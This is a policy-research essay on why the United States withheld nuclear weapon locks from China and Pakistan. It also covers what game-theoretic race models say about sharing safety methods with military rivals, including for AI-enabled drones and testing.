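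## Why did China and Pakistan not get the same help?

The United States helped both China and Pakistan guard nuclear material, but it refused to give either country the nuclear weapon locks called permissive action links (PALs). China first asked for the locks in the early 1980s and asked again many times in the 1990s. Pakistan was wary of American locks, and American officials decided the law did not let them supply any. Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study attributes both refusals to complex technology and weak trust between the countries' weapons experts. This helps explain why China and Pakistan got instruments and fences but no locks, though it explains less convincingly why Russia got so much more than either of them.

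### China's requests for locks

The first request went through Harold Agnew, who had run the Los Alamos weapons laboratory until 1979. In the early 1980s Agnew visited Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, as a private citizen, and the Chinese asked him for help with PALs. According to *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026), Agnew took the request to Washington. Department of Energy officials turned it down, saying that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow such help. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

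In the 1990s China's requests went through Danny Stillman, who had led the intelligence division at Los Alamos for more than thirteen years. *Declaration of Danny B. Stillman* (Stillman, 2001), a sworn statement from a lawsuit over an unpublished memoir, counts nine trips to China between spring 1990 and summer 1999. Stillman made only the first three as a Los Alamos employee, so for most of the decade China was sending its requests through a retired scientist. Stanford University arranged the last three trips.

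The Chinese asked for permissive action links (PALs) on every trip, Stillman said in Coll's *The Man Inside China's Bomb Labs* (2001). They explained that their armed forces had split during the Tiananmen crisis of 1989, which made them worry about who might get control of a nuclear weapon. They wanted older PALs, which they said would make Chinese bombs safer without putting American ones at risk.

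According to Ding, American officials worried that China would learn from a PAL how to defeat the locks on American weapons. The choice of older locks addressed this worry, because an older lock reveals less, provided that newer ones do not share its weaknesses. Kurt Campbell, a Pentagon official at the time, told Coll that the request caused a big debate in Washington. The government declined, and by the mid-1990s China had turned to Russia for the technology.

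### Scientists who also gathered intelligence

Stillman's trips were very useful to American intelligence. He collected the names of more than 2,000 Chinese scientists, photographed nuclear facilities, and gave an official a typed summary after each trip. Hecker writes that when five Americans went to Lop Nur in June 1990, the Chinese knew that three of them had ties to intelligence analysis and gave them extraordinary access anyway.

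China was open because it wanted to repair relations after Tiananmen, and Stillman thought that its scientists were also proud of their work and wanted to show it. The scientists also looked for American secrets. Gary Schmitt, a former White House intelligence analyst, argued that the United States was bound to lose from such exchanges because its weapons programme was ahead, but Stillman's colleagues said that they had learned a lot and given nothing away.

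The joint nuclear tests with the Soviet Union in 1988 and these visits both went ahead despite mutual spying. A host can show guests round a laboratory even if it expects them to report everything they see, but letting them work on a warhead's arming circuits is a much bigger step.

It was also hard to tell which Chinese work was about safety. In October 1994 Hecker visited China's main nuclear weapons laboratory, where scientists said they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer. That same week the laboratory carried out a test without telling its guests. Hui Zhang, a Harvard researcher whose history Hecker cites, reports that the test demonstrated principles for a more advanced warhead. A test in July 1996 did include a safety improvement, an explosive that is much harder to set off by accident.

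### The US-China lab-to-lab programme

In July 1994 the State Department asked the Department of Energy to set up scientific contacts with China, according to *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998). Prindle managed the China programmes at Sandia.

Hecker wanted the programme to include warhead safety. He and his colleagues had concluded that Chinese warheads apparently lacked one-point safety. A warhead is one-point safe if accidentally setting off its explosive at any single point, as a bullet strike might, will not cause a significant nuclear explosion. China seemed to rely on strict handling rules instead. Its scientists said they were interested in working on safety built into the weapon.

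The State Department limited the programme to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear material, and officials from six government bodies supervised the contacts. Much of Washington worried about Chinese spying and possible Chinese links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. The American laboratories had started informally with Russia, but they had to clear their contacts with China in advance. Hecker complains that they lost touch with the Chinese weapons scientists as a result.

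American laboratories did share methods for protecting and accounting for nuclear material with China. An accounting system records how much uranium or plutonium a site should hold. Instruments then measure the contents of containers without opening them, so that staff can notice if any is missing. Chinese specialists had been training in these methods at American laboratories since 1984. In June 1998, the two sides spent a week at a civilian institute in Beijing demonstrating how the parts work together in a complete system. They could do this without discussing warhead design.

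### The Cox report

The programme ended a year later because of a congressional investigation. A House committee led by Representative Christopher Cox first examined whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets, then turned to the weapons laboratories. The chapter on warheads in its report, *PRC Theft of U.S. Nuclear Warhead Design*, alleged that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads. It listed "extensive interactions" with laboratory scientists among China's methods.

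People involved in the exchanges denied being careless. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* states that elaborate controls were in place from the start. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, which reviewed the damage for the Director of Central Intelligence, agreed with part of the Cox report, finding that China had obtained classified warhead information by espionage and that this had probably sped up some of its work. But the panel thought China had used the information to guide its own designs rather than to copy American ones. It also said that contacts between the laboratories could be useful for safety and the control of weapons.

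China did steal secrets, but there is no good public evidence that it got them through the lab-to-lab programme. Hecker says this too, but he ran Los Alamos until 1997 and has an obvious interest in saying so. The Jeremiah panel's advice to look at the contacts separately is more persuasive, and the government ignored it.

China broke off contact with the American weapons laboratories. When the Bush administration tried to resume it, General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw China's nuclear weapons research, asked for a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, the head of the American agency responsible for nuclear weapons, could get his colleagues to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". Work continued with China's civilian institutes, and Hecker believes that Chinese weapons sites benefited indirectly, but the Americans no longer had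 a way to check.

Chinese and Russian weapons scientists began working together in the early 1990s and were still doing so in 2026, mostly on science relevant to weapons. By refusing China, the United States kept its locks secret but lost much of its insight into the Chinese programme.

### Fences for Pakistan

American officials first debated sharing security techniques with Pakistan in 1998, after its first nuclear tests. They returned to the question after the attacks of 11 September 2001, fearing that terrorists might obtain a Pakistani weapon. This led to a secret programme that cost almost $100 million over six years. It bought helicopters, night-vision goggles and nuclear detection equipment, and paid for Pakistani staff to train in the United States, according to Fox News' *U.S. Is Secretly Helping Pakistan Guard Nuclear Arms*. Some of the money went on fences and sensors. The New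 York Times knew about the programme for three years but delayed reporting it until 2007 at the Bush administration's request, according to NPR's *U.S. Helping Pakistan Guard Its Nuclear Arsenal* (2007).

The package did not include PALs, the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. *No PALs For Paks* (Lewis 2007) quotes the newspaper's account of the debate. Many of the US government's nuclear experts wanted to offer the locks because they considered Pakistan's arsenal one of the most vulnerable to terrorists. Officials at the State Department and elsewhere replied that this would violate the Nonproliferation Treaty and American law. Some also feared that the locks would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons.

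The treaty argument is much stronger for Pakistan than for China. The treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states from helping any other state make or acquire nuclear weapons, and it counts only states that tested a device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. China tested one in 1964, so the ban did not apply to it and the Americans had to decide on the merits whether to help. Pakistan first tested in 1998, so it falls under the ban however many bombs it has. It is still debatable whether a lock helps anyone make a bomb. A lock adds nothing to the explosion, but fitting one might involve advice on the circuits that arm the weapon.

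The Atomic Energy Act was a separate obstacle. It restricts sharing information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, which can include the details of a modern PAL. The government can sometimes find ways around such limits if it wants to, as it did for Russia and France. It was less motivated to do so for Pakistan, which made the law a greater obstacle there.

### The hidden "kill switch"

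For their part, Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let the United States block a weapon even after it received the right code, perhaps in the middle of a war with India. Pakistan would have found this hard to rule out, because engineers build modern PALs to resist anyone who tries to take them apart.

Fitting the locks would have required either the United States or Pakistan to reveal something it wanted to keep secret. Pakistan could have built and fitted them itself, but then American engineers would have had to explain how a good lock works. If the Americans did the work, they would have needed to see how Pakistan's warheads were wired.

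Pakistan was reluctant to reveal critical details of its nuclear arsenal to the United States. Former President Pervez Musharraf said in 2009 that it had given American experts "insight" into its command system and the security procedures at its sites, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* (2016). Physics Today's *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (2007) notes a debate in Washington about whether Pakistan's reluctance had made American help less effective. Pakistan's Foreign Office called the press coverage distorted and said that its "red lines" had always been clear, according to Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007).

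Pakistani officials have since said that their weapons carry code locks designed in Pakistan. If so, the country got locks without having to trust an American design, though outsiders cannot judge how good the locks are.

### Feaver's argument about readiness

The political scientist Peter Feaver, who studies how governments control nuclear forces, gave a reason to withhold PALs even from a country that would use them well. A government that trusts its locks may stop storing its weapons in pieces and send them, assembled, to units in the field. American officials had similarly worried in the 1960s that locks would let the Soviet Union keep its missiles readier to fire.

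Those weapons would be in more places where an accident or theft could happen. In a crisis, the government might also send out the codes early in case an attack cut off its headquarters, and the locks would then give the least protection when the danger was greatest.

Pakistan's later history offers some support for Feaver, though it does not show that refusing the locks was wise. In 2011 Pakistan tested a nuclear-capable missile with a range of only 60 kilometres, according to CRS. An army would have to place such a weapon close to the front. Pakistan developed it without American PALs. Pakistan's own locks may have made the missile seem safer, or Pakistan may have wanted it so much that locks made no difference.

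### Ding's explanation

Ding argues that a simple safeguard can be shared by describing it in a speech or shipping the hardware, but a complex one also requires sharing tacit knowledge, such as why a component sits where it does and which earlier versions failed. Engineers who share this knowledge may reveal secrets about their own weapons, so governments will allow it only between groups of experts who have learned that the other side keeps to agreed limits.

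| | Little trust between the experts | Experts who already trusted each other |
|---|---|---|
| Simple safeguard | Passed: the idea of the lock to the Soviet Union, accounting methods to China, fences and detectors to Pakistan | Passed: blankets and railcars to Russia |
| Complex safeguard | Refused: PALs to China and Pakistan | Passed: warhead safety and monitoring methods to Russia |

The theory fits the cases well in this form. It also explains why the American laboratories wanted to begin with basic science and move to warhead safety later. Hecker describes this plan for China, and the Cox report ended it before the two sides reached the sensitive subjects.

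### Whether four cases can test it

Several other explanations fit most of the same facts.

| Explanation | What supports it | What it has trouble with |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity and trust | Only Russia got complex help | China asked for older locks and did not get them |
| Politics | Tiananmen and the Cox report soured relations with China | The first refusal came when China was sharing intelligence with the United States |
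| Law | Officials cited it in both refusals | The treaty's ban on assistance did not cover China |
| Proliferation risk | China had aided Pakistan's programme, and Pakistan's A.Q. Khan sold nuclear technology abroad | Both countries still got other help |
| The recipient's posture | Locks could encourage a country to keep its weapons readier | The same worry did not stop the United States in the 1960s |
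| Danger to the United States | Soviet and Russian weapons could destroy the country | It does not explain why the others got fences but no locks |

Four cases are too few to choose between six explanations. If each explanation predicted "shared" or "refused" for each country by coin toss, any one of them would have a one in sixteen chance of getting all four right, and the chance that at least one of the six did so would be about one in three. The danger each country posed to the United States fits all four cases on its own. The Soviet Union and Russia could have destroyed the United States by accident, China could have hit it with a small number of missiles, and Pakistan could not reach it.

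Comparing different kinds of help to the same country is a better test. China got a measuring instrument but not a lock, though its politics, legal status and proliferation record were the same in both cases. Pakistan likewise got fences but not locks. Something about the technology clearly mattered. It may have been the tacit knowledge that Ding stresses, or simply that locks sit inside a weapon and involve its secrets.

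China's request for older PALs is a problem for Ding's argument about complexity, because the earliest ones were little more than coded switches. Ding could reply that the Soviet Union received only an idea, which China already had by 1990. China wanted help with the technology itself, which would have required closer contact. This is a fair answer, but complexity then depends on what the recipient asks for as well as on the device.

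Trust between experts may be necessary for sharing complex safeguards, but these cases also suggest that governments decide whether it can develop. American and Russian experts came to trust each other because their governments let them meet often and talk about warheads. American and Chinese experts had less chance to build trust because officials restricted what they could discuss, and a political scandal then ended the meetings. Many American experts were willing to share safeguards with Pakistan, but other officials overruled them.

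### What carries over to AI software

The difference between help around a weapon and help inside it also applies to AI. American engineers could show a rival how to stop thieves from copying a drone's software without learning how the drone picks its targets. But a check that prevents the drone from attacking in untested conditions has to work with the targeting software. As with Pakistan's locks, the Americans would have to either see the rival's software and test results to build the check themselves, or explain how their own check works so the rival could build one.

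China's experience also suggests that working together can give away more than sharing documents does. Hecker thinks people in China's weapons programme cared more about how American laboratories worked than about particular secrets. Scientists who returned from the United States brought back better habits in checking computer models and linking experiments to them. Military AI testers who worked with a rival would teach it similar habits, which would help it build more effective weapons as well as safer ones.

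The gap in experience between the United States and China was much wider in nuclear weapons than it is in AI. China had carried out about 45 nuclear tests when it stopped in 1996, compared with 1,054 by the United States, so it had far more to learn from the Americans than it could teach them. China now has strong AI researchers, so it needs less American help and could offer useful methods in return.

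Software makes the fear of a kill switch worse because a supplier can add a hidden function in a later update, so the recipient would have to inspect the software again after every update. But the United States can describe many tests in writing and leave the recipient to program them, much as Soviet engineers built their own locks. Tests shared this way would contain no American code that could hide a switch.

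## Does making safety cheaper for a rival reduce the danger in race models?

In most race models, making safety easier for a rival reduces the danger, but competitors usually offset some of the benefit by moving faster or taking more risks. In a few models, a modest safety improvement makes a disaster more likely. The effect depends largely on what the help changes. Shortening a test from a year to a month leaves the rival less to gain by skipping it, but making a reckless weapon less likely to go wrong gives the rival more reason to field it.

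A race model mathematically describes competitors who each trade safety against performance. The better performer tends to win, and a disaster hurts everyone. Researchers usually solve such a model for its Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor can gain by changing only its own. They built most of these models for races towards very powerful AI, so the results apply only loosely to patrol drones or targeting software.

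### A basic race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the simplest models. In it, several teams, which can represent states, compete to build the first powerful AI.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | The number of teams |
| c | A team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ |
| μ | The highest capability a team can have |
| s | The safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety) |
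| e | Enmity, from 0 (a team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster) |

Each team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to everyone else, and a disaster is worth 0 to all.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Each team then has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the cut brings in εse/μ. It also makes the team's own victory more dangerous, which costs ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

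s = μ / (e × n)

or when s reaches 1, if the formula gives a higher number. For two states with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 0.5, s is 0.25, so the chance of a disaster is 75%.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) interprets μ as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. If safety reduces performance by half as much, the score becomes c − s/2. Doubling every score does not change who wins, so this is the same race as one with scores of 2c − s. Halving the performance lost to safety therefore doubles μ.

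The table gives the chance of a disaster for two states with an enmity of 1, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Cost of safety | Nobody knows any capability | Each state knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (μ = 0.5) | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| Halved (μ = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Quartered (μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Making safety cheaper lowers the risk in every column, because a state gains less by skimping on it. When no state knows any capability, halving enmity (e) has the same effect as halving the cost of safety, since the formula divides μ by e. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that sharing technologies could build trust and reduce enmity. If they are right, sharing testing methods could lower the risk both by making safety cheaper and by reducing enmity.

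In the same model, capability leakage could undo the benefit. When each state knows its own and its rival's capability, the leader wins and chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the level of enmity. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.6, the chance of a disaster is 40%. If the shared methods also speed up the laggard and shrink the lead to 0.4, the leader cuts its safety level and the chance rises to 60%.

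Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) give a similar warning in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. In their model, competitors buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. When better performance makes safety much harder to achieve, a subsidy that brings the competitors closer together leads them to cut corners on safety. A shared testing tool can act like such a subsidy if the trailing state uses the engineers and computers it saves to build better weapons.

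### Risk compensation

In the basic model, a state can become more dangerous only by taking fewer precautions. In reality, it can also choose a more dangerous way to use a weapon. That makes risk compensation possible, in which people take more risks when an activity becomes safer.

In an invented example, a state patrols a disputed strait with armed drones. It can deploy them cautiously, with an operator approving every shot, or aggressively, with the drones firing on their own. Caution gains the state 40 and carries a 2% risk of a disaster, such as sinking a foreign ship and starting a war. Aggression gains it 60 and carries a 30% risk. The state loses 100 if a disaster happens. It subtracts the expected loss from each gain and picks the option with the higher result.

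| Situation | Caution | Aggression | Choice | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original risks | 40 − 2 = 38 | 60 − 30 = 30 | Caution | 2% |
| Both risks halved | 40 − 1 = 39 | 60 − 15 = 45 | Aggression | 15% |
| Both risks cut twentyfold | 40 − 0.1 = 39.9 | 60 − 1.5 = 58.5 | Aggression | 1.5% |
| Aggression gains 80, original risks | 40 − 2 = 38 | 80 − 30 = 50 | Aggression | 30% |
| Aggression gains 80, both risks halved | 40 − 1 = 39 | 80 − 15 = 65 | Aggression | 15% |

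Help with safety is most dangerous when it is good enough to change a state's behaviour but not good enough to make the new behaviour safe. If a rival supplies a method that halves both risks, the state stops asking operators to approve shots, and a disaster becomes more than seven times as likely. The state gains by dropping approval once both risks are divided by more than 1.4, but the risk of disaster then stays above the original 2% until the divisor reaches 15.

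The state's choice makes sense for itself, since its expected result rises from 38 to 45, but part of the extra danger falls on its neighbour. If the neighbour would also lose 100 in a disaster, its expected loss rises from 2 to 15. A state that counted both countries' losses would treat a disaster as a loss of 200. After the halving, it would still prefer caution, with an expected result of 38 rather than 30.

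The kind of help matters as much as the amount. Suppose the neighbour supplies only a better display for the operators who approve shots, which halves only the risk of the cautious deployment. The state stays cautious, by 39 to 30, and the risk falls to 1%. If the neighbour instead supplies a method that halves only the risk of drones firing on their own, the state switches to aggression, by 45 to 38, and the risk rises to 15%.

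In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found this pattern in a more general model of two states deciding whether to deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. When competitors are not deploying the riskiest technologies, risk compensation weakens or reverses the benefit of making those technologies safer. The operator's display avoids this problem because it improves a system the state has already deployed.

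### When the rival is already reckless

The last two rows of the example describe a state with more at stake, perhaps because it is more hostile to its neighbour or cares more about controlling the strait. It was already using the aggressive deployment, so halving the risks halves the danger, from 30% to 15%. This fits the finding by Stafford and colleagues that risk compensation undermines safety improvements when states are still holding back their riskiest technologies, since a very hostile state may have stopped doing so.

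Help is therefore more likely to reduce danger when it goes to a hostile, reckless rival than when it goes to a moderately hostile, careful one. But the careful rival would be much easier to help politically.

A reckless rival can still become more reckless if it has a riskier option. Suppose the state in the last two rows could also let its drones pursue ships out of the strait, gaining 100 with a 60% risk of a disaster. At first, pursuit is worth 40 and the aggressive deployment 50. Halving the risks raises these values to 70 and 65, so the state switches to pursuit, and its risk of a disaster is 30%, the same as before the halving.

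The Safety-Performance Tradeoff model, by Trager and four colleagues, includes a performance boundary, a level beyond which better performance is too costly to be practical. Modeling Cooperation, a research group that built an online version of the model, explains that safety improvements always reduce risk for competitors at the boundary, because they cannot use the extra safety to gain performance. Competitors far from the boundary may use all of a small improvement to gain performance, leaving total safety no higher. Total safety rises only once the improvement is large enough to bring them to the boundary.

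Modeling Cooperation thinks that safety improvements are very unlikely to make matters worse overall in practice. In the Safety-Performance Tradeoff model, they do so only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula decides who wins. The invented example shows a large increase in risk partly because the state has only two choices. A real military could adjust in smaller steps, such as by letting drones fire on their own only at other drones. But if the safety improvement helps engineers design better weapons, the boundary moves, and competitors that were at it will have room to take more risk.

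Catching up can also make a laggard safer, which complicates the earlier warning about capability leakage. Stafford and colleagues found that a very hostile laggard not far behind the leader will gamble on a risky technology because it cannot win otherwise. If it catches up, the shared risk falls. A less hostile or much weaker laggard uses the risky technology only after it has caught up. Armstrong and colleagues found no benefit from a closer race because the leader always wins in the full-information version of their model, so a laggard has no reason to gamble.

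### How much of the benefit a race gives back

Risk compensation may cancel only part of a safety improvement. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much it cancels in a model of three AI companies. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. A faster company has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a disaster caused by any of them ruins all three. In the baseline, the companies use half their computing power for capability and reach the end of the race in 18 months, with a 75% chance of a disaster along the way.

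Gan then makes safety research more productive for everyone.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if the companies kept their old speed | Computing power spent on capability | Risk after they speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| 2 times | 32% | 95% | 44% |

Better safety research lowers the risk in every row, but the faster race cancels between 26% and 34% of the benefit. This share is smaller when productivity doubles than when it rises by half. When productivity doubles, the companies spend 95% of their computing power on capability, the most the model allows, so they have reached something like the performance boundary.

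Each company speeds up because it gets the full advantage of arriving early but counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. A shared limit on the computing power they may use for capability would lengthen the race to 69 months and cut the risk to about 6%, a far larger reduction than even doubling safety productivity achieves. Better safety methods are therefore a poor substitute for an agreement to slow down, at least in this model.

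The 75% and 18 months come from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not measurements. The one-third loss is similarly uncertain. But the calculation shows that risk compensation can be substantial without making a safety improvement worthless.

### Whether better safety encourages restraint

Safety knowledge can also affect whether rivals slow down at all. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can change speed at any time and see each other's changes. They think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Safety advances at a steady speed, g, below the companies' top speed of 1. A disaster becomes possible when the more advanced company's technology gets ahead of safety. The companies can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing no faster than safety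 does.

A company's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. In the simplest version, the danger has a constant rate λ whenever technology is ahead of safety. Racing is the only stable outcome if λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), and pacing is the only one if λ is above (1 − g)α. Between those thresholds, either can happen, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

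With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and λ = 0.9, λ lies between the two thresholds of 0.5 and 1, so the companies might race or pace. If they share methods that speed up safety research and raise g to 0.6, the thresholds fall to 0.4 and 0.8. Only pacing is then stable, because the companies lose less by waiting for safety to catch up. If the shared methods instead halve the danger of being ahead of safety, λ falls to 0.45, which is below both original thresholds, and only racing is stable.

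Both kinds of method would count as safety research, but a faster way to test a drone encourages the companies to wait for a safe one by shortening the wait, while an emergency shutdown encourages them to deploy an untested drone by limiting the damage it can do. A state that wants its rival to wait should therefore prefer to share the faster test.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by contrast, models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything, and finds that a worse catastrophe does not deter the competitors and even widens the conditions under which they deploy too early. A competitor that holds back still suffers if its rival causes the catastrophe. Sharing the prize removes the pressure to deploy early. Contests over military AI probably fall between a winner-take-all race and a shared prize, since a better targeting system is valuable but seldom decides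 a rivalry permanently.

Restraint also depends on how well each side can see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh found that pacing is harder to sustain when companies hide their newest technology for longer, because a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), companies facing a high risk of disaster want to stop only if their rivals stop, and poor monitoring turns the race into a war of attrition. Both problems would probably be worse between militaries, whose programmes are much more secretive than commercial ones.

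### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader could ask for something in return for its knowledge. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the leader shares technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology while most of them promise not to build nuclear weapons.

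The pact enforces itself because the leader stops sharing if the laggard breaks its promise, and the laggard goes back to racing if the leader stops sharing. The laggard's threat to race explains why sharing knowledge can work where paying money fails. If the leader paid the laggard to stay out of the race, the laggard would fall further behind every year until it could no longer race effectively, and the leader would have no reason to keep paying. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to remain a threat.

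When the rewards for winning are high, the pact works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too large nor too small. A leader that is far ahead has little to fear from the laggard and little reason to share, while a laggard that has almost caught up has too good a chance of winning to give up. According to Stafford and Trager, neither side needs perfect monitoring, which matters for software that is hard to inspect.

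Supporters of sharing safety methods usually look for knowledge that leaves the recipient's forces no stronger. The pact, however, depends on the recipient becoming more capable, because otherwise the recipient's threat to resume the race weakens. The United States could hardly keep China out of a contest over autonomous drone swarms by offering only advice on incident reports. It would have to share something China valued more, and Congress would probably object.

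Safety research can support restraint without such large transfers. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that agree to pause their most advanced AI. The pause becomes harder to maintain as computing power grows, because a country that cheated could pull ahead faster. With illustrative numbers, the countries can sustain the pause for 18.9 months. If they also do matching amounts of safety research and can verify this, the limit rises to 25.5 months, since the pause becomes more valuable and cheating less tempting. Halving the cost of monitoring instead would raise the limit from 18.9 to 31.8 months.

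### What rivals learn about each other

Safety knowledge also tells the recipient how advanced the sharer is. An account of a failed test, for example, may reveal that a drone can already recognise ships at night. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, examine what happens when states learn each other's capability. They extend the model of Armstrong and colleagues so that the better performer does not always win. If state 1 performs at level k₁ and state 2 at level k₂, then

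chance that state 1 wins = 1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

where exp is the exponential function and m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how much a small lead matters. With a lead of 0.5, state 1 wins 62% of the time if m is 1, and more than 99% of the time if m is 10.

When states learn each other's capability and find they are far apart, they compete less, because the laggard has little chance of winning and the leader has room to be careful. If they find they are close, they may drastically cut safety to get ahead. This second effect outweighs the first only when the race is very decisive. In one of the paper's examples, with high enmity, openness becomes more dangerous than secrecy once m, which measures decisiveness, passes about 6. At that point, a lead of 0.5 wins 95% of the time.

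The missile race of the 1950s shows how dangerous secrecy can be. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 such missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race. But the Soviet Union had a reason not to disclose how weak it was, and a state that is behind in military AI would have the same reason to keep its test results secret.

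In the space race, however, the United States learned from the public launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik that it was slightly behind in a close contest, and sped up its own programme.

The United States and China look fairly close in many areas of AI, which suggests caution about sharing anything that reveals exactly how close they are. But a lead in military AI is probably less decisive than a lead in the races where openness does the most harm, since an army with slightly better targeting software can still lose battles.

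Emery-Xu and colleagues' basic model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. This fits military AI badly, because in practice the state with the second-best drones fields them too. In a version of the model where the loser's mistakes also count, the total risk rises, partly because each state receives less of the benefit of its own care. This strengthens the case for helping a laggard, whose weapons can start a war even if they are inferior.

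### An experiment with human players

Almost all of this work assumes that competitors calculate their interests perfectly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned more right away. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last, so players could not plan around a known end.

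The player who had gone further won 100 units, while a single round paid 0.6 to 2.4 units. But a winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the task. The risk of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The main analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

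The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. Participants' general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

This is mildly encouraging about risk compensation. Lowering the maximum risk from 90% to 60% is like giving both players a better safety method, and they did not play noticeably more recklessly in response. But many were already playing Unsafe often, so they had limited room to become more reckless, like the state that gained 80 from aggressive deployment. The group with a 10% maximum, which the researchers added later, played Unsafe more often, though the difference was not significant in the analysis of later rounds.

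The other player's choices seemed to matter more. When two players were level and one had just played Safe, that player had nearly twice the odds of switching to Unsafe if the opponent had just played Unsafe. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, but this result was weaker and depended on how the researchers analysed the data. The researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance, and the results are associations, so they do not prove that one player's choice caused the other's.

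If the pattern holds for governments, a state might do more to calm its rival by visibly testing its own weapons properly than by handing over testing tools. The experiment offers only weak support for this, because each player's recklessness endangered only that player, whereas a state's accident in a military race can also harm its rival. Officials also answer to superiors and have years to think, unlike people playing a short online game.

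### What nobody has measured

The models disagree largely because they make different assumptions about the rival and the help.

| Assumption | Help reduces danger more if | Help reduces danger less, or increases it, if |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the method | It makes precautions quicker or cheaper | It makes reckless use less dangerous |
| Room for bolder use | The rival already uses its boldest option | The rival is holding bolder options back |
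| Victims of a disaster | Mostly the rival itself | Mostly other states |
| Value of winning | A small lead brings little advantage | The winner takes nearly everything |
| Capability leakage | The gap between the states stays about the same | Two states that were far apart become nearly equal |

Researchers have not measured the parameters of these models in any real military. They do not know how often AI weapons would cause a serious international accident, or how much a shared testing method would reduce that rate. They have chosen values for enmity and decisiveness to see what follows, and nobody knows what values would describe China, Russia or the United States.

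The biggest gap in the evidence is how commanders respond to safer weapons. A useful study would follow a military whose targeting software became more accurate and record whether the military then stopped requiring an operator to approve each shot. Some people feared a similar response, known as risk compensation, in which nuclear locks would lead the Soviet Union or Pakistan to keep weapons readier for use, but the history of those arsenals does not show how large the effect was.

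The models also treat each state as a single decision-maker. In an army, one office tests a drone, another buys it and a commander decides how to use it. The commander may never read the test report. If so, a better test would not make the commander bolder, but it might not make the commander more careful either, and then sharing the method would change very little.

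## Which safety knowledge can be shared without giving away military capability?

The safest knowledge to share is about how an organisation checks its weapons, such as who approves them, when engineers must repeat a test, and how many trials are enough. The riskiest is about how a particular weapon senses, decides and fails. Capability leakage takes three forms, although race models usually treat it as a single quantity, and a precaution against one form may do nothing to prevent the others.

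### Three kinds of leakage

Shared safety knowledge can make the recipient's weapons work better. Suppose engineers want to stop a drone from mistaking fishing boats for warships when jamming degrades its radar images. They add noise to the training images, blank out parts of them, and train the software until it still labels the boats correctly. The drone is then less likely to attack a fishing boat, but it is also better at finding a warship that uses jamming to hide. The same training produces both effects, so a state cannot share one without the other.

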